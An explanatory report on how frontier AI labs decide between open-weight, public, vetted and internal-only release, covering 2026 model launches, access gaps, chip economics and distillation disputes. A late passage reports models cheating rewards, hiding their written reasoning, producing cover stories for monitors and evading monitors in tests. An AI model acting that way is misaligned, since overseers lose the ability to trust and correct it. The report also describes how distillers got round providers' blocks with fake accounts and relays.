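# Wide or narrow access to the most capable AI models: the choice facing frontier labs

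## Ways of giving access to an AI model, from open weights to internal use

A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. It must decide whether to open each finished model to everyone, to customers it has checked, or only to its own staff. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, selling to the general public became the usual choice. In April 2026, however, Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected institutions and companies. Tanabe (2026), in *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?*, reads that decision as an early sign that AI may split into two tiers, one for the public and one with restrictions on users and uses. Tanabe adds that the split may not last, depending on how soon widely available models catch up and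 how strictly the restrictions are enforced.

A model of this kind is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, whose values are set during training. Answering a request means running it through those weights on specialised chips and repeating the calculation for every word or fragment of a word in the answer. In the simplest designs, each fragment takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter. That is about three billion operations for GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and far more for current models. Every extra question therefore ties up expensive hardware, whereas an extra user of ordinary software costs its maker almost nothing. The cost per question can also grow. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers now let models use more computing power on intermediate steps before they answer. A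 lab that opens a model to the public therefore needs chips to serve it, which could otherwise be training the next model or running the lab's own experiments.

### Five forms of access

There are many levels of access between open and closed models, though people often speak of a choice between the two. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six levels. The dispute over frontier models mostly concerns the five in this table.

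| Form of access | Who can use the model | Who can watch its use | Can the lab withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone who has the hardware, or rents it | Whoever runs each copy; the lab sees nothing | No |
| General release through an app or API | More or less anyone who signs up or pays | The lab | Yes, from one user or from all |
| General release with safeguards | The same public, except for the requests that the safeguards block | The lab, partly through automatic filters | Yes, and it can also tighten or loosen the safeguards |
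| Vetted access | Users whom the lab or a government has approved | The lab, if it hosts the model | Yes, if it hosts the model |
| Internal deployment only | The lab's own staff | The lab | Yes |

With open weights, the lab publishes the model's parameter file for download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that this falls short of full open source, because the lab usually withholds the training data and training code. It also stresses that release is irreversible, whereas a lab that keeps a model closed can still open it later. A company that hosts a model can monitor it, limit how fast anyone uses it, cut off a customer, repair a faulty safeguard or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the company loses all of these controls over a copy that someone else has downloaded. The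 new holder can retrain that copy, remove its refusals and pass the result on without the lab knowing. Even harmless retraining can accidentally weaken a model's safety training.

Hardware limits who can use the largest open-weight models. These models take so much computing power and skill to run and retrain that Tse and colleagues expect the danger to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Because publishing a model's weights does not mean everyone can use them, *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release, which makes a component available, from access, which also depends on resources and ease of use.

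In a general release, the weights stay on the provider's computers. People use the model through an app or through an API, which lets customers' own programs send requests to the model. As an example of the value of this control, OpenAI (2024) told the US government that, together with Microsoft, it had detected state-linked hacking groups using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 and disrupted their operations. If the weights had been public, the groups could have run the models on their own machines without any contact with OpenAI.

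A lab can safeguard such a release with training and filters that make the model refuse certain requests or pass them to a weaker model. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added more safeguards in 2025, after tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. These measures let the public use most of the model's capabilities while the lab withholds those it considers dangerous. But filters screen requests with little information about who sent them, which makes it hard to distinguish a security engineer from a burglar who asks the same question about a lock.

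Vetted access means checking people before letting them use a model. It suits tools that few people need and many could abuse. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of drug-discovery software, which is useful mainly to pharmaceutical researchers but can easily be used to find new poisons. Anthropic provides vetted access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes letting only credentialed researchers download risky open-weight models, as with medical databases such as the UK Biobank. However, anyone who downloads a model's weights can pass them on. In 2023 Meta gave researchers the weights of its LLaMA model case by case, and a week later they had leaked onto a public file-sharing network. Hosting the model avoids that risk, though approved users can still share a password or a screen. Solaiman nevertheless considers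 gating a useful barrier.

The last option is internal deployment, in which the lab that built a model uses it for research, coding or other work. Every lab also uses its released models this way. When a model is used only internally, outsiders cannot study it and, in the extreme case, do not know it exists. They may still benefit from it. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists options for models too risky to release, including publishing the tools or technologies an AI has developed while withholding the AI itself. In the drug-discovery case, the medicine could be available to everyone even if only a few people had access to the software.

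### Four meanings of democratisation

Labs often describe wide access as democratisation. Seger and colleagues distinguish four meanings of that word. Democratising use means making it easier for a wide range of people to use AI. Democratising development means helping more people take part in designing and building it, which usually requires some sharing of models. Democratising profits means spreading the wealth that goes to whoever builds and controls AI. Taxes could do this, as could a "windfall clause", a firm's binding promise to give away a meaningful part of its profits once they pass, say, 1% of world economic output. Democratising governance means spreading influence over decisions about AI, including who gets access.

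These kinds of democratisation can conflict. If the public wanted a dangerous model kept under restriction, democratic governance would require less use and development. Seger and colleagues think governance should then take priority, because wide access is good only so far as the people it affects want it. They would prefer that people say "broad accessibility" when they only mean "available to everyone". Researchers have mostly not followed this advice. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined papers on language technology and machine learning that used the word "democratization" or a variant of it, and found that 75% gave no goal for it. The goals that did appear were mainly more access and more use.

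OpenAI's first commercial product shows that a lab can widen access to a model without sharing control over it. When OpenAI (2020) opened an API to its GPT-3 models, it admitted a limited group of testers, reviewed every application before it could go live, and cut off uses that it judged harmful. By March 2022, less than two years later, the company had abolished the waiting list and anyone in a supported country could sign up, according to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). OpenAI still chose the countries, wrote the rules and decided whom to cut off. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) cites two exercises in public input, Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, as first steps by labs toward sharing such power.

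One might object that wide access protects people whether or not they get a vote, because it stops any one group from holding all the capability. OpenAI's founders shared this view, which is older than any of these products.

### From open research to iterative deployment

In the mid-2010s, the debate over openness was about publishing research. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) took openness to mean putting all relevant source code into the public domain and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. Leading developers came fairly close to this. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work, sometimes with the code.

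The later journal version, Bostrom (2017), examines how openness affects two problems: getting very advanced AI to do what its designers intend, and getting whoever controls it to use it for the common good. Openness looks bad for the first problem because if everybody has the same algorithms, more developers are close to the front and the leader has less room to be careful. If a safety measure takes six more months once the rest of the system is complete, a team in a tight race that stops to do the work may lose its lead to a team that does not. A team may also lose its lead by using a safe version of a system that runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

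Openness does better on the second problem, since a crowded field makes it harder for one developer to monopolise the benefits. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom was less sure, because openness favours those already rich and powerful if computing power is the scarce resource. If the last missing piece is instead an idea, openness could make it more likely that a small group supplies it and gains control of the future.

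API customers can use a model but learn little about how to build one, although rivals can train their own models on its answers, a practice known as distillation. Selling API access probably does less than publishing to help rivals catch up. It also gives people less independence, since the seller can withdraw access.

OpenAI moved away from full openness in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs on almost any topic. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced the model, but OpenAI released only a much smaller version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. The company admitted that some researchers could reproduce the full model, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for discussion. It released larger versions in stages,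 with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, in a forerunner of vetted access, four research institutions studied the larger versions early, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface.

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, reported minimal evidence of misuse over those nine months. They had watched public forums, where some people talked about abusing GPT-2 but showed little technical understanding. They acknowledged that this method could not reveal much about criminal groups or states. Withholding the model was also becoming less useful, because a student in Munich had replicated GPT-2, though the student decided against publishing the copy, and a group at Brown University had published a similar model.

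A year later, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access to the model. It gave three reasons: the income would pay for research, few outsiders could afford to run such a large model, and the company could act against misuse after release. Other large companies were closing their models too. In Solaiman's survey of systems from 2018 to 2022, language models below six billion parameters tended to be open, while more powerful ones tended to be closed, especially those from big companies.

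OpenAI concluded that deploying GPT-3 to paying customers had taught it far more about misuse than research alone could have. It had capped the length of the model's outputs because it worried about long disinformation articles, but a trial indicated that such caps had little effect on violations of its rules. It also stopped hundreds of people who were trying to misuse the model, often for things that had hardly figured in its risk assessments, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

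This experience is the basis for iterative deployment, the policy of releasing each level of capability as it arrives so that society can adapt and the developer can learn before the next one. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to understand what is happening and to regulate it while the stakes are still fairly low. The policy assumes that progress is continuous, so that each model is a fair guide to the next. If capability jumps, the lessons may not apply. OpenAI also said it would change its plans if the dangers of deployment came to outweigh the benefits, and that it might then limit a model to trusted users.

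The debate over open weights continued after the move to APIs. In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open-sourcing (Fortune, 2025). That August, OpenAI released new open-weight models. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), but other developers' open models already did about as well.

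In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the old nervousness about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. He is very likely right about GPT-2. The model made errors such as describing fires burning under water, and much stronger models have been free to download for years. But the worry in 2019 was about bulk spam and fake news, so a false alarm then is little evidence about the risks of models whose makers cannot rule out that they would help a novice build a biological weapon.

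## The claim that labs now keep their best models back, tested against their releases

The strongest version of the claim is that the leading labs are turning away from selling their best models. On this view, they already have unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and their staff use these models to write code, prove theorems and build the next generation. As models improve, they become more dangerous to release and more useful to keep, so eventually the public will get only older or weaker models, while the best stay with the labs and perhaps a few partners and governments.

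This argument combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that labs delay some models, which release dates can confirm or refute. The second is that the access gap, the difference between what a lab's staff and outsiders can do with its models, is growing. That depends on how fast models improve as well as on how long outsiders wait. The third and strongest is that labs are abandoning general release, which is partly a claim about their plans. The record of 2026 clearly shows delays, gives some support to a growing gap, and so far contradicts the idea that labs are abandoning general release.

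### Five sources of an access gap

Outsiders can fall behind a lab's staff even if the lab releases every model. *Model access for third-parties*, a post from mid-2026, lists five ways this can happen, starting with the one its author expected to be most severe:

1. Non-release: the lab never deploys its best model outside, or deploys it only to partners such as the military.
2. Deployment lag: outsiders get the model, but months after the staff.
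3. Safeguards: outsiders get a version that refuses requests which the staff's version would answer.
4. Cost and rate limits: outsiders cannot afford to use the model as heavily as the staff do, or the lab caps their use.
5. Tuning: staff can retrain the model for their own tasks and outsiders cannot.

The post describes five things that can hold back outside safety researchers and auditors, but the same things can hold back any customer. It predicts that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months.

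Safeguards probably deserve a higher place on the list. The author doubted that they would matter much, having heard no complaints from safety researchers and expecting identity checks to solve any problem that arose. Complaints then appeared in the replies, mostly about Claude Fable, the version of Anthropic's strongest model sold to the public, which has filters for hacking, biology and some AI research. One researcher called the hacking filters "a huge issue" for a team that studies how to control untrustworthy models. Another, who works on strategy at the research group Forethought, was blocked fairly often. A question about whether the human brain is "undertrained" went straight to a weaker model, though someone else suspected that the biology filter was the cause. But one user put about two million tokens (word fragments) of research on the inner workings of small models through Fable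 without trouble.

Some of these users could apply for an exemption. Anthropic and OpenAI had programmes that loosened the hacking safeguards for approved organisations, but a commenter knew of no equivalent for AI research. According to another reply, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, did not have access to a version of Fable without the AI research filters.

By contrast, the price of using a model of this class fell by about two thirds in seven months. Once approved partners had used up their free credits, Anthropic charged them $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Claude Mythos Preview. Fable 5 cost $10 and $50 in June, according to *Behold Mythos!*, and its successor, Fable 5.2, cost $8 and $40 in November. Staff may still run far more copies than a customer can pay for, but the price per token accounts for a shrinking part of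 the gap in access.

The author also expected little harm from the lack of tuning, because a lab will already have trained its model well for its own tasks and the skills should carry over to other people's work. One reply pointed out that this holds better for people who use a model than for people who study it, who may need to retrain it or inspect its internal workings to find out how it behaves under pressure. It also warned that a lab might restrict its best model to a small group of employees, in which case even the lab's own safety researchers could lack access.

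### How long outsiders waited in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a delay. Early in training, the model showed signs of such strong abilities that Anthropic held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, before letting staff use it widely. The review was meant to make sure that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Staff received an early version on February 24, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. On April 7 the company announced Mythos Preview and said it would not offer it to the general public, mainly because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without help. Anthropic's formal safety policy did not require the decision.

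The table gives the dates for the main models of 2026. A dash marks a missing date.

| Model | First internal use | Vetted or limited access | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24 | Announced April 7; some partners had it weeks earlier | None |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | – | June 9 (Mythos 5) | June 9 (Fable 5), later suspended for a time |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | – | By October 6 (Mythos 5.1) | By November 9 (Fable 5.1) |
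| Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | Before November 9 | November 9 (Mythos 5.2) | November 9 (Fable 5.2) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | Outside testers, before release | Before September 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Before September 3 | September 3 | From September 4, in steps |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | By October 28 | – |
| Gemini 4 Neon | – | – | November 18 |

Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it. Their lead over many of the approved partners was shorter, because Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says those partners had already been using the model for several weeks by then. Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public, but it put Fable 5 on general sale on June 9, 63 days after the announcement and 105 days after staff began using Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company considered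 its new guardrails good enough for a public release.

Fable 5 is the safeguarded version of a newer model, Mythos 5, so the 105 days measure how long a level of capability took to reach the public, not the delay of a single model. The full wait was longer, because a US government order soon took both new models off the market. In late June, four months after Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview, the public could not buy the most powerful models. The delay for this class of model therefore falls within the predicted three to six months.

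By November, Anthropic was no longer giving approved users access before the public. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release of one model to both groups on the same day, with strong hacking and biology safeguards on the public version. Staff still had access first, and during testing before the release the model helped Anthropic's engineers complete software migrations that they would otherwise have found infeasible.

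OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra quickly, although it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability on OpenAI's own scale. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI launched Astra to customers in its Daybreak programme on September 3, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that Business customers and subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month began to receive it a day later, ahead of those on the $20 plan. OpenAI planned to reach paid ChatGPT users and the API within about a week, according to Horne (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*.

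OpenAI's staff had Astra for longer than that, but it is unclear how much longer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model had to pass a test of its behaviour before any internal use, then go through a restricted period before staff could use it more broadly as a coding agent, but gives no dates for either. SiliconANGLE reported that Astra had also solved several Erdős problems, mathematical questions that had been open for decades, before its public release.

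Google's record is also mixed. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index while only selected users could try it (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, October 2026). Three weeks later, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks.

Labs have delayed releases this long before. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and later spent about six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, so the public waited longer for GPT-4 than for Fable 5. Anthropic's decision in April 2026 was more unusual because it had finished a model and described it in detail, but declined to sell it to the public. *Claude Mythos*, by thezvi, calls the model the first since GPT-2 that its developer at first withheld from all public use.

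The table is biased, however, because it leaves out models that labs never announce. Labs usually publish dates for the models they release, so the table can show that they delay some models, but not how many they never release.

### Whether the gap is growing

The gap could grow because outsiders wait longer, or because models improve more during the same wait. There is little evidence that waits are getting longer. Only Mythos Preview has a known date for its first internal use, and one case can't show a trend. *Model access for third-parties* predicted that delays would lengthen because governments would become more involved and stronger models would need more vetting and safeguards. It also acknowledged that labs need revenue and can speed up their own testing. In the months that followed, the public got Astra about a day after the first outside customers did, and got Fable 5.2 at the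 same time as them.

There is better evidence that each month of waiting now matters more. *Over eight months of progress in two* examined Anthropic's results on the ECI, an index that combines many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model in early April, scored about 153, and Mythos Preview scored about 161. Anthropic had previously needed roughly six months to gain eight points, but these two models came out two months apart. By this measure, customers limited to Opus 4.6 were about six months behind at the earlier pace of progress.

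The size of the acceleration is uncertain. If the trend changed with Opus 4.5, the annual gain for Anthropic's models rose 86%, from 15.5 points to 28.8. If it changed with Opus 4.6, the gain more than quadrupled, but that estimate depends heavily on Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed the jump to causes other than AI doing its research.

For 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a small team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that AI assistance probably accounted for around 80% of the current acceleration. Different analyses of the tests put the speed-up anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other labs' models lowers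 the estimate to 1.4 times.

Fable 5 was released 105 days after the first internal use of Mythos Preview. By these figures, a lab working at twice the old pace would make roughly as much progress in that time as it used to make in seven months. At 1.1 times the old pace, the equivalent is slightly less than four months, and at 2.9 times it is about ten. So a lab could keep its delays constant, or shorten them a little, and still leave the public further behind.

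A fixed lead gives staff a growing advantage only if the pace of progress increases. Suppose that a model's uplift, the number of times faster people work with it than without AI, doubles every six months. Staff who are three months ahead then always have about 1.4 times the uplift of everyone else. If the doubling time drops to three months, the same lead gives them twice the uplift. In the terms of *Model access for third-parties*, the ratio Uplift(*T*) / Uplift(*T* − *δ*), where *δ* is the delay, rises over time only when progress is faster than exponential.

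Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. METR also had only limited access to the unreleased models. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but says those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-driven research.

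Safeguards also make the size of the gap depend on what a person uses the model for. The release of Fable 5.2 on the same day as Mythos 5.2 closed most of the gap with approved users for people who write ordinary software, but it did much less for biologists whose requests the filters block. A growing gap is plausible, mainly because progress has sped up. However, the evidence comes largely from one company, and the lowest estimates show almost no acceleration.

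### Whether labs are abandoning general release

Anthropic and OpenAI have both kept releasing strong models, and they would presumably release fewer if they were giving up on general release. Anthropic put three versions of Fable on sale between June and November. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the latest performs much better than any earlier Anthropic release. OpenAI followed GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra, and 19 days later added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to Astra's system card.

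Anthropic also did roughly what it had promised in April. When it withheld Mythos Preview, it said it eventually wanted customers to use models of that class at scale, but first needed safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs. It began selling such a model two months later. It also widened vetted access. In April it chose 11 outside launch partners and more than 40 other organisations to receive Mythos Preview. In June it had no clear timetable for a broader scheme, but on October 6 it opened one with three levels of access, for which security teams could apply. By November it had a similar programme for the life sciences.

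These releases bear on a forecast in *Model access for third-parties*, which was written while the public had no access to Mythos-class models. The author thought it plausible that this generation would be the last to become widely available, and later put the chance at "Maybe 10%?" Widely available meant that more or less anyone could buy access, so a special deal with a drug company such as Pfizer would not count. The author thought a good test would be whether PauseAI UK, which campaigns to halt AI development, could use Claude 6.

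If "generation" means a level of capability, the 10% scenario has probably failed already. OpenAI said at launch that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), and then sold it to ordinary subscribers. If "generation" means the next major version of Claude, the question is still open. The same post also made a bolder forecast, still unresolved, that labs would more likely than not refrain from widely deploying AI systems better than human AI researchers before achieving superintelligence.

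Other researchers had similar expectations before the events of 2026. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews held in August and September 2025 with 25 people at frontier labs, universities and other organisations. Twenty of them clearly addressed whether labs would release models capable of AI research. Ten expected labs to keep such models internal, four expected public deployment, and six gave answers in between, such as that it would depend on the company. On a looser question, 17 of the 25 expected labs or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for themselves.

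Participants who expected labs to keep such models mostly mentioned the risk of helping competitors and the shortage of computing power, while those who expected public release mostly mentioned the need for revenue and investment. The sample is small and not representative. Of the 182 researchers invited, 25 took part, some of them recommended by earlier participants. Only seven worked at a frontier lab at the time.

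The interviewers also defined research-capable models broadly, as systems "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". Models on general sale in late 2026 very likely meet that definition, so the majority's prediction looks wrong if taken literally. It is more accurate as a prediction about partial access. Anthropic sold Fable to everyone but put filters on some AI research, and one participant had foreseen that labs would keep their largest models and sell cheaper ones trained from them.

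Some participants expected Meta to be an exception because of its tradition of publishing weights, but Meta had already begun to sound more cautious about it. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". A lab can stop publishing weights and still sell access to its models, so the statement does not show that Meta planned to keep its best models for its own staff.

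The most direct evidence of a possible change of plan is an Axios investigation from November 24, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates and reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. The sources described these models as far more powerful than the released ones, and difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests.

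Part of the trouble comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and earns rewards for passing tests. As models become more capable, they get better at cheating for a higher score. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced models have sometimes hidden that reasoning or produced a cover story for the people monitoring them.

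Some employees thought the control problem could be fixed. One proposal was to reserve future frontier models for internal deployment, while other employees wanted the companies to stop training new models. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson announced an end to general release.

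Mills does not name a model that either company has decided never to release, or give test results that would show how far ahead the unreleased models are. It is also unclear how many employees favour each option. The sources are anonymous, and the most worried employees may be the most willing to talk to a reporter. Still, there are more than two dozen of them, so there is little reason to doubt that the debate is real. Its outcome is less certain, especially as OpenAI has already released a model, Astra, with one of the problems the employees describe. According to its system card, Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers tell it to. In response, OpenAI added more monitoring to the public version, which takes significant computing power.

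The clearest public sign that labs have stronger models in reserve comes from mathematics. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. These results show what people inside the labs could do at the time, but an unreleased model may just be awaiting release. Astra was also solving open problems before its launch, and soon after the launch anyone with a subscription could use it.

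In another option from the Axios report, labs could keep their best models to themselves and sell products built on them for business, science or mathematics. Labs took a similar approach with early deployments of their most capable models, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026). Anthropic's partners, for example, could use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity. Under such an arrangement, a drug company might still get its new molecule and the lab would still be paid, but the public could no longer use the best model directly. The change would be harder to detect than an outright end to releases, because the lab's sales could keep rising.

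## Commercial reasons to sell a model or to keep it

A lab that keeps a model to itself gives up whatever customers would have paid for it. That makes commercial sense only if the lab has a better use for the chips, fears that selling the model would strengthen its rivals, or has products of its own that would earn more than the model.

### Scarce chips

In the May 2026 essay *Cut Off*, the policy writer Anton Leicht calls access to frontier models a zero-sum game because chips that serve customers can't also run the lab's own research. Anthropic was so short of chips at the time that it was looking for spare capacity in other companies' data centres, including one belonging to its rival xAI. It had also limited how much customers could use Claude, especially at certain times of day, according to *Release tension* (2026), a news analysis of the restricted launches that April.

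Ten of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed raised this trade-off. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might be worth $1,000,000 in AI researchers' salaries. If so, serving customers would make sense only at a huge markup. But this comparison leaves out what the lab does with the revenue. Suppose an hour on a set of chips costs $3 to rent, and customers pay $9 for the answers it produces. The revenue from one hour of serving them would then pay for three hours of research, if there are more chips to rent. So serving customers takes chips away from research while chips are sold out, but over a longer period the revenue funds research.

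A lab facing a shortage also has more reason to raise prices than to refuse customers. Anthropic charged five times as much for Claude Mythos Preview as for Opus 4.6, then its best public model, and OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to its higher-paying subscribers first. Refusing customers at any price makes commercial sense only if the lab expects the research advantage of keeping the model to itself to be worth more than customers would pay, and the size of that advantage is uncertain.

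Leicht doubts that falling prices will end the scarcity, because they apply to last year's capabilities rather than this year's best. In Leicht's view, Mythos-level ability might be very cheap in a year, but "Mythos 2" would not cost less than Mythos, and a firm whose competitors use the best model would still have to pay for it. Leicht adds that frontier capabilities have been getting more expensive for years.

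List prices support only part of Leicht's argument. Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a fifth of the Mythos price. Claude Fable 5.2, the best public Claude model in November, cost $8 and $40. The price of Anthropic's best public model thus rose 60% in seven months, as Leicht would expect. But Fable 5.2 is also newer and stronger than Mythos Preview and costs about a third as much, which shouldn't happen if Leicht is right. Earlier prices don't fit a steady rise either. Korinek and Vipra (2024) found in *Concentrating Intelligence* that OpenAI cut the cost of a given amount of GPT-4 output by 92% in under 18 months while improving the model.

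The price of a finished job also depends on how many tokens the model uses, though, and a model that reasons for longer uses more. List prices also don't show what labs think their chips are worth. According to Stratechery's June 2026 essay *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that a $200 subscription bought $8,000 worth of Claude tokens, or $14,000 worth from OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Most subscribers presumably use much less, but a lab that always had a better use for its chips would probably not offer such a discount.

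### Distillation and the time left to recover costs

In distillation, a developer asks a strong "teacher" model many questions, keeps the useful answers and trains a cheaper "student" model on them. A Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes an early example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation is attractive because a team can pay for an expensive query once and then reuse the answer. The student learns only selected skills from the teacher, and training it still requires advanced chips.

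The lab that built the teacher risks losing its customers before it has earned back the cost of training. A lab pays that cost once, and can charge a premium only while its model is clearly better than cheaper ones. According to Korinek and Vipra, users in September 2024 would have preferred the top-ranked model to the second in only about 52% of requests, and prices barely covered the cost of running the models. They thought this came close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical goods undercut one another until the price just covers the cost of supplying one more unit. Leicht expects a lab to have about six months before someone distils its model, and doubts that it can earn enough in that time.

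In a hypothetical example, a model costs $5 billion to develop. The lab earns the same profit on it every month, after paying for the chips that run it, until rivals match the model and the profit drops to zero.

| Time from completion until rivals match the model | Monthly profit needed if sales start at once | Monthly profit needed if the lab first holds the model back for two months |
|---|---|---|
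| 3 months | $1.67 billion | $5 billion |
| 6 months | $833 million | $1.25 billion |
| 12 months | $417 million | $500 million |

The last column shows the case where rivals catch up through their own research, whether or not the model is on sale. Waiting is then very expensive, especially for a lab with a short lead. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argued that labs recoup much of their training cost in the first few months of broad availability, so every week of delay hurts. Ball announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he was moving to that company, so he has an interest in the matter.

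If rivals can catch up only by distilling the model, they can't start until they have access to it. A lab that waits two months to sell therefore earns its income later, but can still charge a premium for just as long. So a lab whose rivals do their own research should sell quickly, while one whose rivals rely on distillation has less reason to hurry and more reason to check who its customers are.

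The illustration is too harsh in assuming that a model earns nothing once rivals have matched it. If the lab kept earning a fifth of its monthly profit for another year, the requirement in the six-month case would fall from $833 million to about $595 million. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled Claude Fable 5 on important tests only 37 days after Fable 5 went on sale. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that for 98% of customers the remaining difference was not worth paying 10 to 20 times more. But Anthropic's price for its best public model fell by only a fifth between June and November, so enough customers were probably still willing to pay more for a better model.

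### The 2026 dispute over distillation

American and Chinese officials disagree about how much of this catching up comes from distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using over 24,000 fake accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, Just Security reported. That is about 1,500 times the number of examples in the Shanghai project. In July the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's model in this way, though it defended open-weight models in general, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

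The National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a much more detailed accusation on September 8. Their joint advisory named the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and argued that distillation was the core of how they develop models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists some of the allegations:

- DeepSeek had run organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024. Its famous training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of the data it obtained this way.
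- Moonshot had taken millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT since mid-2025.
- Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026.

The companies allegedly hid their traffic behind fake accounts, resellers who strip out identifying data, and grey-market relays known as "transfer stations". When a provider blocked one route, the operators automatically switched to another. In some prompts, they asked a model to narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which could expose steps that the provider keeps hidden. The agencies wrote more cautiously that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

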